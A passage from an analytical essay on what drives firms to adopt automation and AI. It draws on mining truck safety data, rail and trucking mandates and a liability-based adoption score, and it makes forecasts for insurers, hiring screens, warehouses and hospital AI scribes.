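The figure of 51 incidents per million hours looks like the faulty one. The averages imply that the trucks worked about 1.1 million hours in total, which matches the paper's description. Driverless trucks had 432 incidents, and the paper suggests that the number rose every year. If so, at least 86 happened in the last year. At 51 per million hours, the trucks would have needed 1.7 million hours in that year alone. The 91% drop is therefore probably too large, and the comparison between the two kinds of truck is safer to use.

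The 11% difference understates the drivers' gain, however, because the incidents differed in kind. The hours and injury rates in this table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Trucks with drivers | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Approximate truck hours | 585,000 | 499,000 |
| Incidents per million hours | 968 | 866 |
| Injuries to drivers or technicians | 136 | 3 |
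| Injuries per million hours | 233 | 6 |

Almost half of the driverless incidents were lane breaches, in which a truck drifted out of its assigned path, and another 31% were possible collisions detected by the system. Drivers' injuries were mostly to the back, shoulders and neck, caused by rough roads, long hours in the seat and heavy loads dropping into the truck. Taking the driver out of the truck prevents nearly all of these injuries, even if the truck has just as many mishaps.

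A company that counted only the incidents filed under safety would also make its driverless trucks look safer than they are. Pascoe and colleagues at first searched the mine's database only for health and safety incidents, and missed many that involved driverless trucks because staff had filed them under "financial".

### Company comparisons and new kinds of accident

Rio Tinto reported a much larger difference than Pascoe and colleagues found. Its sites with driverless trucks had about 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours, compared with 2.76 at its other sites. But most of the driverless sites are in Australia, while the others are more often in other countries. Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that the sites may differ in other ways. Road design, training and the habit of reporting near misses could explain part of the gap. A comparison within Western Australia, where about 18%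 of Rio Tinto's iron ore trucks still had drivers, would be more convincing. BHP said Jimblebar had 75% fewer collisions than its mines without driverless trucks, but this is also a comparison between different sites.

Driverless trucks also have kinds of accidents that trucks with drivers rarely have. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 incidents involving driverless trucks in the Western Australian mining regulator's summaries from January 2010 to May 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver got in the way of a driverless truck, and seven of these ended in a collision. In ten others, a truck lost its grip, typically on a wet road.

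WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes one of the collisions, which happened at Jimblebar in 2014. On a night shift, the control room directed a driverless truck to turn right and loop around to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. A worker driving a water cart toward the intersection had a screen that showed the truck's path, but didn't realize the truck was about to turn. The truck detected the cart too late to stop from about 40 km/h. The cart driver had minor injuries, which aren't among the three injuries in the table.

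Five years later, two driverless trucks at another site drove off as workers were about to board them. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, the trucks had stopped after a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed. Staff thought the trucks had lost contact with the control system, but the trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact. When staff switched off the last of those vehicles, the trucks resumed their earlier instructions, sounded their horns twice and moved. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other stepped out of the way. The trucks could not detect a person about to climb aboard.

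Drivers can also rely too much on driverless trucks to brake. In 2018, someone drove a light vehicle through an intersection less than 10 meters from a driverless truck, which braked to avoid it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop, and point out that the same behavior could be fatal on a wet road.

Trains have had similar problems. In May 2024, five people repairing a broken-down Rio Tinto locomotive had to run from a driverless ore train about to hit the back of their train, according to Australian Mining Review's *Rescuers narrowly escaped autonomous accident says industry*.

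Two accidents in 2018 suggest that the new risks don't cancel out the benefit. In May, a driverless truck slid on a wet ramp and rolled onto the side where a driver would have sat. In August, a driver lost control of a loaded truck on a ramp, hit a bank of earth and died, according to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267*. I think driverless trucks improve safety, probably by a lot for drivers, but the size of the improvement is much less certain than the 91% drop suggests.

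### What the safety payoff is worth to a mine

A large safety payoff can still be a small part of a mine's gain from driverless trucks. Pascoe and colleagues cite five fatal haul truck accidents in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012. Suppose that 1,000 haul trucks worked in the state and that each fatal accident cost the mine $40 million in compensation, legal fees and lost output. Preventing all five accidents would have saved about $15,000 per truck per year.

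Injuries are far more common. At Jimblebar's rate, drivers of a truck that runs 5,500 hours a year would have 1.3 injuries a year. If each injury cost the mine $20,000, a high estimate for a strained back, preventing them would save about $26,000 per truck a year.

The safety benefit totals $41,000 a year per truck, even assuming that the mine pays for all the harm. In the earlier example of an Australian iron ore mine, each driverless truck saved $555,000 a year on staff. Safety would add only about 7% to that saving. This is enough to persuade a mine that is almost ready to buy, but it doesn't explain why so many mines have bought driverless trucks.

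The proportions would be different in China, where the cost of accidents could matter about as much as wages. In the example based on the Yimin coal mine, the labor saving was only $64,000 a year per truck. Compensation for injuries is probably lower there too, but inspectors may close a mine after an accident, and the mine could lose far more from the closure than from the compensation.

The labor saving may include some of the safety benefit. If drivers will accept the risk only for an extra $5,000 a year, a truck that needs four and a half drivers costs an extra $22,500 a year to staff. A mine that removes the drivers saves this money and records it as a saving on wages. The same applies to the cost of hiring for jobs that few people want because they are dangerous. Even a firm that never considers safety can therefore respond to it, as long as its workers know the risks and can find other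 jobs.

### Dangerous work that firms still leave to people

If accident costs drove automation, underground coal mining should be among the first jobs to be automated. Methane can explode, the roof can fall, and miners breathe coal dust. In 2020, an explosion at the Grosvenor mine in Australia badly burned five people. The table compares several mining jobs, using Haight and Burgess-Limerick's review.

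| Work | Danger to the people doing it | Reported gain in output | Automation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving trucks in open pits | Collisions, rollovers, back injuries | 12% to about 30% | Spreading quickly |
| Loading rock in underground metal mines | Collisions, rock falls, diesel fumes | About 24% | Partly automatic in more than 50 mines |
| Cutting coal along a long underground face (a "longwall") | Explosions, rock falls, dust | 5% to 10% | Remote supervision at several Australian mines |
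| Digging coal tunnels and bolting the roof | Rock falls, explosions, dust | Unknown | Mostly manual despite decades of research |
| Running excavators in open pits | Lower | Possible but unproven | Aids for the operator only |

Danger alone doesn't predict which mines firms automate first. Automation has spread most where it also raised output. Firms have automated less in coal tunnels than in open pits, although tunnels are more dangerous. At the automated longwall that Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited, only two miners had moved to a control room on the surface. Most of the crew still worked underground, although in less hazardous places.

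Danger to miners can make automation more profitable, as with underground loaders. Miners have to leave the area when others are blasting rock, but a driverless loader can keep working, so the mine gets more hours of use from it. A manager could accurately describe buying one as a safety measure or as a way to increase output.

These jobs differ in profit, but some are also much harder to automate. The satellite signals that guide driverless trucks don't reach underground, and the shape of a coal tunnel changes as miners dig it. American researchers were already working on automatic coal-cutting machines in the 1990s, but nobody has yet made a fully autonomous one work. Technical difficulty therefore explains much of the delay in tunnels, but less of it in longwalls, where remote supervision already works.

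Regulation also affects adoption, at least in the United States. *Barriers to the Commercialization and Adoption of New Underground Coal Mining Technologies* (LaTourrette, Regan and Van Abel, 2023) identified 24 barriers from interviews with companies and other interested organizations, about 15 of them regulatory and six economic. The most common complaint, in 29 of 75 interviews, was that the government takes so long to approve new equipment that companies don't bother to develop it.

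The number of barriers doesn't show how much each one matters, and a company that sells equipment has a reason to blame regulators. Luxbacher (2023), in *Barriers to automation in the US*, asked a workshop group from other kinds of mining to weigh the barriers to automation. The group gave economics 35%, public acceptance 32% and regulation only 3%. Luxbacher still expects regulation to be a major barrier in underground coal.

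Slow approval also makes development less profitable, especially in a small market. Suppose a manufacturer spends $2 million to get a machine approved. That adds $2,000 to the cost of each machine if it sells 1,000, but $100,000 if it sells only 20. Approval serves a good purpose, since faulty electrical equipment can ignite methane, but in a shrinking industry it can keep out machines that would have made the work safer.

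### Safety technology that the law required

A firm may decline a safety device because other people bear most of the harm, just as shops had little reason to buy chip readers. If a device costs $30,000 a year and prevents $50,000 of harm, of which the firm would pay 40%, it saves the firm $20,000, less than its cost. A law requiring the device would make society $20,000 a year better off, but if the device prevented only $10,000 of harm, the law would make society $20,000 worse off.

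American railroads, for example, were slow to adopt such a device. In 2008, a commuter train engineer in Los Angeles missed a red signal while texting, and the train hit a freight train, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100. Congress then ordered railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015. The system tracks trains by radio and satellite and brakes automatically if the engineer goes too fast or passes a stop signal. It saves almost no labor because the engineer stays in the cab.

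In September 2015, 20 of 29 railroads expected to finish installing positive train control one to five years late, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Positive Train Control*. The next month, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and let railroads apply for up to two more years. A government report the following year showed that some had yet to equip a single locomotive, according to PBS. In December 2017, a speeding train derailed at DuPont, Washington, and three people died. The derailment was later cited at a U.S. Senate hearing as the kind of accident that positive train control can prevent. Railroads completed the installation at the end of 2020, 12 years after the law that required it.

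Besides the expense, railroads had reason to delay because the system had to work across companies, whose trains often run on each other's tracks. The GAO noted that even the few railroads that expected to be on time might not be able to use it fully until others had finished. When the Federal Railroad Administration wrote the detailed rules, it estimated that the costs would be roughly 20 times the safety benefits. By that estimate, most railroads wouldn't have bought the system even if they had paid for all the harm from accidents. In practice they didn't bear the full cost of a disaster, since the law capped what they owed passengers for one accident at $200 million in 2008.

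The rule requiring truckers to record their driving hours electronically shows that firms can adopt a required device without getting the expected safety benefit. American truckers may drive only a limited number of hours a day, and many kept paper logs that were easy to falsify. From December 2017, the law required most of them to use electronic recorders. In 2015, the government had predicted that this would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

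Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested whether the rule requiring electronic logging devices reduced crashes, using millions of roadside inspections and federal crash records from January 2017 to September 2018. The largest trucking companies already used the devices, partly because they help with dispatching, so the rule hardly affected them. The researchers could therefore use these companies as a comparison group for smaller ones.

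The worst violations of the limits fell by about 36% soon after the rule began and by more than half once inspectors enforced it strictly, according to EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019). But crashes didn't fall, and they rose by 11.6% among drivers who worked for themselves and by 9% among firms with two to 20 trucks, according to the University of Arkansas's *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*. Citations for speeding and other unsafe driving also increased.

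Scott and colleagues think that drivers made up for lost time by driving faster. Truckers are usually paid by the mile. A driver with 10 hours left and 600 miles to go has to average 60 miles an hour. If a warehouse keeps the truck waiting for an hour, the driver has to average 67 to finish on time. With a paper log, the driver could have left the wait off and driven for longer at the same speed.

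The increase in crashes is less certain than the improvement in hours. The study covers only the first six months of strict enforcement, which began in April 2018, and drivers and customers may have adjusted since. Freight demand was strong in 2018, and small firms may have hired inexperienced drivers to meet it. But the study found no sign of the large reduction in crashes that the government had predicted.

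### When safety moves adoption

Firms buy safety devices voluntarily when the devices are cheap and the likely victims are their own workers. *Investment rising in mine site safety-related technologies* reports a GlobalData survey of 150 senior staff at mines. Over five years, the share that had invested in collision-avoidance systems rose from 62% to 72%, and the share for systems that detect tired drivers rose from 53% to 72%. Neither system replaces the driver, so labor savings can't explain the increase. But cameras that detect tiredness also let managers watch drivers, so control may be part of the motive.

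Some companies also act before the law requires it. South Africa regulates collision avoidance in mines, but Rio Tinto started its own program for underground mines elsewhere in 2020, according to International Mining. The program also aimed to reduce vehicle fires and diesel pollution. A mining company bears more of the cost of an underground collision than a printer does of a misprinted dose, because the mining company knows who got hurt, has to compensate them and may have to stop work.

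When a technology would mainly protect people outside the firm, firms usually need pressure to adopt it. A new rule on who pays for losses can provide that pressure, as it did for shops that bought chip card readers. A law can also require the technology itself, but then the technology has to prevent the harm directly. Positive train control does this by applying the brakes even if the engineer does not. A driving-hours recorder only makes it harder for truckers to lie about how long they have driven, and those still paid by the mile could take other risks.

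## Predicting where AI will be deployed

A forecaster can estimate the adoption rule's terms for one task at one kind of firm, predict whether such firms will buy the system, and check later whether they did. The rule needs more detail first, because G, its term for "every other private gain", includes most of the rival explanations.

### A score for each task

The score is the firm's expected yearly gain from a system:

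Score = L + M + V + K + B + D + R − C − (s × H)

L and M are still the labor saving and the value of extra machine hours, and s is still the firm's share of H, the harm the system adds. The other terms are these:

- V is what the firm gains by acting or answering sooner.
- K is the gain from monitoring, including extra pay the firm no longer needs to offer to prevent slacking.
- B is the liability effect, the firm's saving on harm that happened even before it had the system. If the firm used to pay a share s₀ of a yearly harm H₀, then B = (s₀ − s) × H₀.
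- D is the later value of the records the system collects this year.
- R is the gain from how rivals and investors react, including customers the firm would lose if only its rivals adopted.
- C is the yearly cost of the system, now minus any savings on fuel and materials.

The firm should adopt AI if the score is above zero. Each gain counts only once, so if cameras let a warehouse pay less, the saving belongs in K, not L.

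The score applies to a single use of AI, the unit Castellacci wants researchers to study. The forecaster also has to define in advance what counts as using AI. Castellacci cites research in which 7% of American firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, but 17% said they used it in some business function.

### When other people bear the harm

Let A stand for everything in the score except the last term. The firm adopts when

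A > s × H

If a firm pays for none of the harm its AI system causes, it will make the same decision whether the system hurts nobody or thousands of people, and preventing injuries won't count in a system's favor. If the firm pays a small share of the harm, the harm affects its decision only when it is very large. For example, a firm that gains $100,000 a year from a system and pays 2% of the harm will keep the system until the harm exceeds $5 million a year.

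The effect of raising s depends on whether the system adds or prevents harm:

- **It adds harm.** The firm adopts only while s is below A / H. If A is $100,000 and H is $400,000, the firm stops once it has to pay more than 25% of the harm.
- **It prevents harm but doesn't otherwise pay.** Raising s can make the firm buy it. The earlier $30,000 device that prevents $50,000 of harm becomes worth buying once s passes 60%.
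- **It prevents harm and pays anyway.** The firm buys it whatever s is.

A firm that pays for all the harm it causes may still adopt AI when society loses overall, if part of the firm's gain comes from other people. Suppose the firm's gain, A, is $100,000, of which $70,000 (T) comes from customers, and the harm, H, is $50,000. If the firm pays for all the harm (s = 100%), it still gains $50,000 and adopts, although society loses $20,000. For the firm's gain to match society's, s would have to be 1 + T / H, or 240%.

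A law can also make firms pay for a larger share of the harm from software errors than from human errors. If a firm pays for 60% of the harm from software errors and 20% of the harm from human errors, then switching to software that cuts the annual harm from $100,000 to $50,000 would raise the firm's bill from $20,000 to $30,000. The law would then discourage the firm from using software, even though software is safer.

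*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm whose AI makes it more vulnerable to security breaches. Outsiders lose e times as much as the firm does, so the firm's share of the total damage, which this report calls s, is 1 / (1 + e). If e is 3, the firm bears a quarter of the damage. In the model, firms deploy at least as much AI as would be best for society, and sometimes more.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, add the risk that a firm can't undo its decision. In their model, a new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Society should adopt it in a sector only if

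gain this year > chance that the disaster strikes this year × chance of being stuck × loss from being stuck

With chances of 1% and 50% and a loss of $10 billion, the yearly gain has to exceed $50 million. Firms count only their own part of the loss, so they adopt too fast. They may also adopt in the wrong order, because the sectors where AI most harms outsiders aren't always the ones where it most harms adopters. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is disinformation, which could damage democracy while earning money for social media companies. A separate tax for each sector can correct the order, which a single tax on all sectors generally can't do.

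### Scoring a truck, a ship and a lender

The table scores three cases from the sectors already covered, in thousands per year. The truck is one driverless truck at an Australian iron ore mine. The ship is the Belfast–Antwerp container ship that Kooij and colleagues studied, fitted with open-water navigation software that is assumed to save 0% to 2% of its fuel.

A hypothetical lender receives 100,000 consumer loan applications a year, and software decides 60% of them without a clerk. That saves $900,000 in clerks' time but requires $300,000 of new staff. Faster answers bring in up to 3,000 more borrowers, worth $200 each. The software also wrongly rejects some applicants, who together lose $1 million a year by borrowing elsewhere on worse terms. The lender pays 2% to 10% of that loss.

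| Term | Haul truck (US$) | Ship navigation (€) | Consumer lender (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor saved (L) | 555 to 641 | 0 to 67 | 600 |
| Machine hours (M) | 89 to 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed (V) | 0 | 0 | 0 to 600 |
| Data (D) | 0 | 0 | 0 to 300 |
| Monitoring, liability effect, rivals (K, B, R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System cost, minus fuel saved (C) | 300 to 1,000 | −43 to 22 | 300 to 800 |
| Harm the firm pays for (s × H) | −41 to 0 | unknown | 20 to 100 |
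| **Score** | **−270 to 1,696** | **−22 to 111** | **−300 to 1,180** |

All three ranges include zero, so the score doesn't show that every mine, shipowner or lender will adopt AI, only what their decisions depend on. A mine's decision depends on the price of the system and whether its processing plant is full. A shipowner's depends on the fuel saving and whether the flag state allows a smaller crew. A lender needs enough applications to spread the cost, so a small one will rent software or go without.

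The zeros are also judgments. For example, a lender whose rivals already answer in a minute might lose customers by waiting, which would add to R. In the middle of its ranges, the lender gains $500,000 before counting harm, so it would give up the software only if it had to pay for more than half of the harm.

The score's terms came from these sectors, so a good match with them doesn't test it. The next four cases are a better but imperfect test, because some adoption figures for them already exist and the lawsuit over Workday's hiring software helped define the liability term. The forecasts therefore run to the end of 2028.

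### Insurance claims

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorization, before a treatment. In 2025, regulators from 16 states surveyed 93 health insurers about AI, which they defined broadly enough to include ordinary statistical models. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports that of the 76 companies selling individual plans, 52 used or were exploring AI to approve these requests, and nine to deny them. A separate industry survey by DataSpring found that 44% of medical plans used AI in prior authorization in 2025 and 33% in paying claims.

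Suppose an insurer gets 700,000 requests a year to cover treatments that appear to meet its rules, and each takes a reviewer ten minutes at $50 an hour. Software that approves them would save $5.8 million a year in reviewers' time. If it wrongly approves 1% of them, for treatments averaging $500, the insurer loses $3.5 million, and at 2% it loses $7 million. The insurer pays for these mistakes itself, so it should automate approvals of cheap, routine treatments and keep people on the expensive ones.

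Denials should look attractive to an insurer too, because patients bear most of the harm from mistakes. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, patients or doctors appealed 11.7% of denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded, according to figures cited in *Model act on insurer's use of AI* (Carroll, 2025). If the denials that nobody appealed were wrong half as often as the appealed ones, insurers would have reversed only about a fifth of their wrong denials. These figures cover all denials, whether or not the insurer used AI. In a survey Carroll also cites, 24% of patients who had a claim denied said their health declined.

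Insurers probably hold back from letting AI issue refusals because these, unlike AI approvals, attract lawsuits and new laws. The industry also wants to issue at least 80% of its electronic approvals in real time by 2027, according to Becker's *How payers are 'embracing AI's benefits'*.

We forecast that by the end of 2028, nearly all large American health insurers will use software to approve requests, mainly to save reviewers' time, and fewer than a quarter will say that the software denies any without a clinician. If the share reporting such denials reaches even half the share using software for approvals, the forecast is wrong and insurers care more about refusing to pay than we assumed in the score.

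Insurers' answers to regulators may not show all of AI's influence on denials. If a program approves the easy requests, marks the rest as doubtful, and sends them to a hurried clinician, it influences denials without issuing any itself.

### Hiring screens

The Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional body, found in 2025 that 43% of organizations used AI in human resources, up from 26% a year earlier. That figure includes writing job advertisements, so fewer than 43% use AI to screen applicants, which means ranking or rejecting them before a person reads their applications.

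Suppose an employer gets 50,000 applications a year and a recruiter spends two minutes on each at $45 an hour. Software that reads them first saves $75,000 and costs $40,000. If the employer runs a 1 in 200 risk each year of a $2 million discrimination settlement, its expected legal cost is $10,000, and the software still saves it $25,000 overall. An employer with 500 applications saves only $750 in recruiter time, so it will use screening software only if the software comes with a service it already pays for.

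Wilson and Caliskan (2024) measured bias in such systems by having three language models compare résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. The models favored names associated with white people in 85% of tests. These models are now old, so the rate may be very different for current software. The total harm is also hard to estimate, because when a screen wrongly rejects one applicant, somebody else usually gets the job. The remaining harms are unfairness, a worse match for the employer, and the damage to people whom many employers reject with the same software.

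By the end of 2028, most employers with hundreds of applicants per opening will screen with AI, mainly to save recruiters' time. This forecast is wrong if use doesn't rise with the number of applicants per job. The Workday lawsuit provides a second test. If it raised the yearly risk of a settlement to 1 in 50, the expected legal cost would be $40,000, more than the screen saves, and employers like this one should drop it. If they keep it, they either expect to avoid the cost or want the screen for another reason.

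### Warehouse supervision

Many warehouse workers carry scanners that record each item they pick. Software can use those records to assign the next task, compare workers and warn the slow ones. An OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers, published in 2025, found that 90% of American firms used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, compared with 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The survey covered many industries and included simple programs, so the share of warehouses using AI this way is probably lower.

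Suppose a warehouse employs 500 pickers at $45,000 a year each, and software that costs $150,000 raises output per worker by 3%. The gain is $675,000, most of which belongs in K. The faster pace causes ten more injuries a year, each costing $40,000, and the employer pays half. Each worker would also pay $500 a year to avoid the extra strain. The total harm is $650,000, of which the employer pays $200,000, or 31%.

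The employer buys the software because it gains $325,000 a year, even though society loses $125,000. It would refuse only if it had to pay for more than 81% of the harm.

Software that tracks workers may contribute to injuries, but the evidence doesn't separate its effect from other causes. A US Senate committee staff report found that Amazon's warehouses, which track work closely, recorded over 30% more injuries in 2023 than the industry average. Amazon disputed the report, and differences in robots, goods and record-keeping could explain part of the gap.

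By the end of 2028, we expect most large warehouses with scanners to use AI both to assign tasks and to score individual workers, because the scanners already record the necessary data. If monitoring is the motive, warehouses that pay by the item should buy less of this AI, since their workers already have a reason to work fast. If they buy just as much, that would suggest the gain comes from better planning, as it mostly did with dispatching systems in American trucks.

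### Documentation in hospitals

AI scribes listen to a conversation between a doctor and a patient and draft the medical note. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) covers the 2,784 American hospitals that keep records with Epic, the largest vendor of hospital record systems. By June 2025, 62.6% of them had adopted a scribe or were installing one.

Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* compares more than 1,800 clinicians who used AI scribes with 6,770 who didn't. The users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on notes and saw one more patient every two weeks, which brought in an extra $167 a month per clinician. If a scribe costs $200 a month (an assumption), the hospital loses about $400 per clinician per year, counting only that revenue.

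Lower turnover is one of two other gains that could make up the difference. Writing notes contributes to burnout, which can lead doctors to quit. If replacing a doctor costs $500,000 and scribes lower the yearly chance that a doctor quits by half a percentage point, the hospital saves an average of $2,500 per doctor each year, more than it earns from the extra visits. This saving belongs in L, which includes turnover.

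More detailed notes can also justify higher bills. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky's *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* (2025) cites a Texas cancer practice where documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit, and quotes a vendor that advertises its scribe's effect on "revenue-cycle performance". Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found that at six health systems with scribes, the share of established patients' visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. The study had no comparison group, and the billing rules changed in 2021. Scribes also spread mostly near the end of the period, so they can't explain the whole rise.

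Advisory Board (2026) cites a study in which doctors with scribes brought in about $3,000 more a year. Some of that comes from extra visits, so adding it to the $167 a month would be wrong.

Insurers have started to respond. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically paid many high-level visits at one level lower unless the notes clearly support the higher level. If scribes raise each doctor's billing by $10,000, and insurers then cut their rates enough to take $10,000 back from every doctor, hospitals with scribes end up where they started and those without lose $10,000 per doctor. Every hospital then has a reason to adopt scribes, although none gains, as with the traders' faster links. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) warns that insurers, employers, patients or taxpayers could bear the higher costs.

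After adjusting for other differences, *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals* found that 70.2% of nonprofit hospitals had adopted the tools, compared with 28.8% of for-profit hospitals. Adoption was also higher where staff had more patients each, at 73.1% in the busiest quarter of hospitals and 61.7% in the least busy. Both results fit the retention motive better than the billing motive, which would lead one to expect more adoption at for-profit hospitals. But the sample had only about 330 for-profit hospitals, and the study assigned adoption by health system, so a few companies' decisions could account for the ownership gap.

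In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had doctors check 356 AI-drafted notes from their own 2024 visits. The doctors found that 5.3% contained an error that risked serious harm if uncorrected, such as a wrong dose. In a separate set of 960 notes, doctors had left 14.9% unedited. If they were as likely to leave a dangerous draft unedited as any other, about 1 note in 130 would have kept a dangerous error. They probably edit bad drafts more often, though an edited note can still contain a mistake. The pilot didn't count errors in notes that doctors wrote themselves, so even the sign of H is uncertain.

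Ontario's purchasing rules suggest that accuracy can count for little. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that, of the 530 points a vendor could score, accuracy was worth 20 and presence in Ontario 159. A vendor needed 371 points to pass and could do so with a zero for accuracy. All 20 approved note-taking systems made errors in tests, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Physicians replied that the tests dated from 2024 and that doctors are supposed to review the notes, according to JMIR. Ontario didn't require doctors to confirm in the software that they had done so.

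We expect more than 85% of American hospitals on Epic to have AI scribes by the end of 2028, mainly to keep doctors and secondarily to protect billing. If hospitals that earn nothing from more detailed notes, such as those on fixed yearly budgets, rarely adopt scribes, then keeping doctors isn't the main motive. A new nationwide study, described in a University of Minnesota School of Public Health article on scribes and health spending, could show whether scribes actually increase billing.

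Doctors may not use an AI scribe that their hospital has bought. In a study described by Mass General Brigham, only 32% of users turned it on for more than half of their visits. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 experts in medicine, law, journalism and public services, and found that fear of personal liability is one factor in whether people use the AI their employer provides. The share s can therefore be low for the hospital but high for the doctor who signs the note.

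### A simpler rule

A forecaster could ignore most of the considerations above and predict that AI goes where it can do the most wage-weighted work. This means estimating the share of each job's tasks that AI can do and multiplying it by the wages paid for that job. The method needs only public data and gets the broad pattern right. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of American firms used AI in some business function around the end of 2025, compared with 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance, where office wages are high.

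The two rules give different predictions for warehouse supervision. Suppose a warehouse has 20 supervisors earning $70,000 each, and software that costs $150,000 can do a tenth of their work. The wage-weighted rule predicts that the warehouse won't buy the software, because the work it can do is worth only $140,000 in wages. The score predicts that it will, because the gain comes from the 500 people the software monitors.

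The score and the wage-weighted rule also make different predictions about insurance denials. Reviewing a doubtful request takes longer than approving a routine one, so denials probably cost more in wages per case, and the wage-weighted rule gives no reason to automate them less than approvals. But insurers use or explore AI for approvals almost six times as often as for denials. This supports the score only if insurers answered the regulators honestly.

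However, the score has nine terms, and a forecaster who adjusts them after seeing the result can make the score fit any outcome. The wage-weighted rule is much harder to adjust in this way. A fair test would fix both sets of predictions in advance and compare how well each rule ranks uses. Because 82% of firms used no AI in any function, always predicting "no" would be right for most firms, so only predictions other than "no" should count.

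### What an outsider can see

| Term | Public evidence | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Labor saved | Job postings, staff numbers in annual reports | People the firm would otherwise have hired |
| Machine hours | Machine prices, output per machine | Whether the firm could sell more |
| Speed | Advertised answer times | Customers lost by answering late |
| Monitoring | Contract clauses on individual records | Whether managers use the records to discipline staff or hold down pay |
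| Liability and harm | Insurance exclusions, liability caps, lawsuits | Harm that victims never trace |
| Data | Contract rights to reuse records | What the records are worth to the firm |
| Rivals and investors | Earnings calls, dates of share sales | Whether the firm would have bought without an audience |

Public buyers disclose the most about how they choose AI. Ontario's scoring sheet shows how many points accuracy was worth, whereas a private hospital chain can keep that information to itself. Castellacci also points to public inventories of individual AI uses, including one of 3,611 applications reported by American federal agencies. Agencies don't have shareholders or sell to customers, so their choices may be a poor guide to what companies will do.

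Insurance terms help predict where firms will deploy AI because insurers put a price on harm that a firm might not estimate itself. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) used a language model to simulate firms' decisions. With insurance available, 84% of the simulated firms adopted AI, compared with 75% without it, and the average number of bankruptcies fell from 4.33 to 1.33. Real managers may behave differently, but the direction of these effects is plausible because insurance replaces a rare, ruinous loss with a steady premium. If premiums rise for one use of AI but not for another, an outsider can predict that firms will drop the first.

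The motives for adopting AI that are hardest to observe are avoiding blame, following fashion and strengthening threats in pay talks. A forecaster can at best infer them when a firm keeps a system whose observable costs exceed its observable benefits, and even then the firm may have made a mistake.
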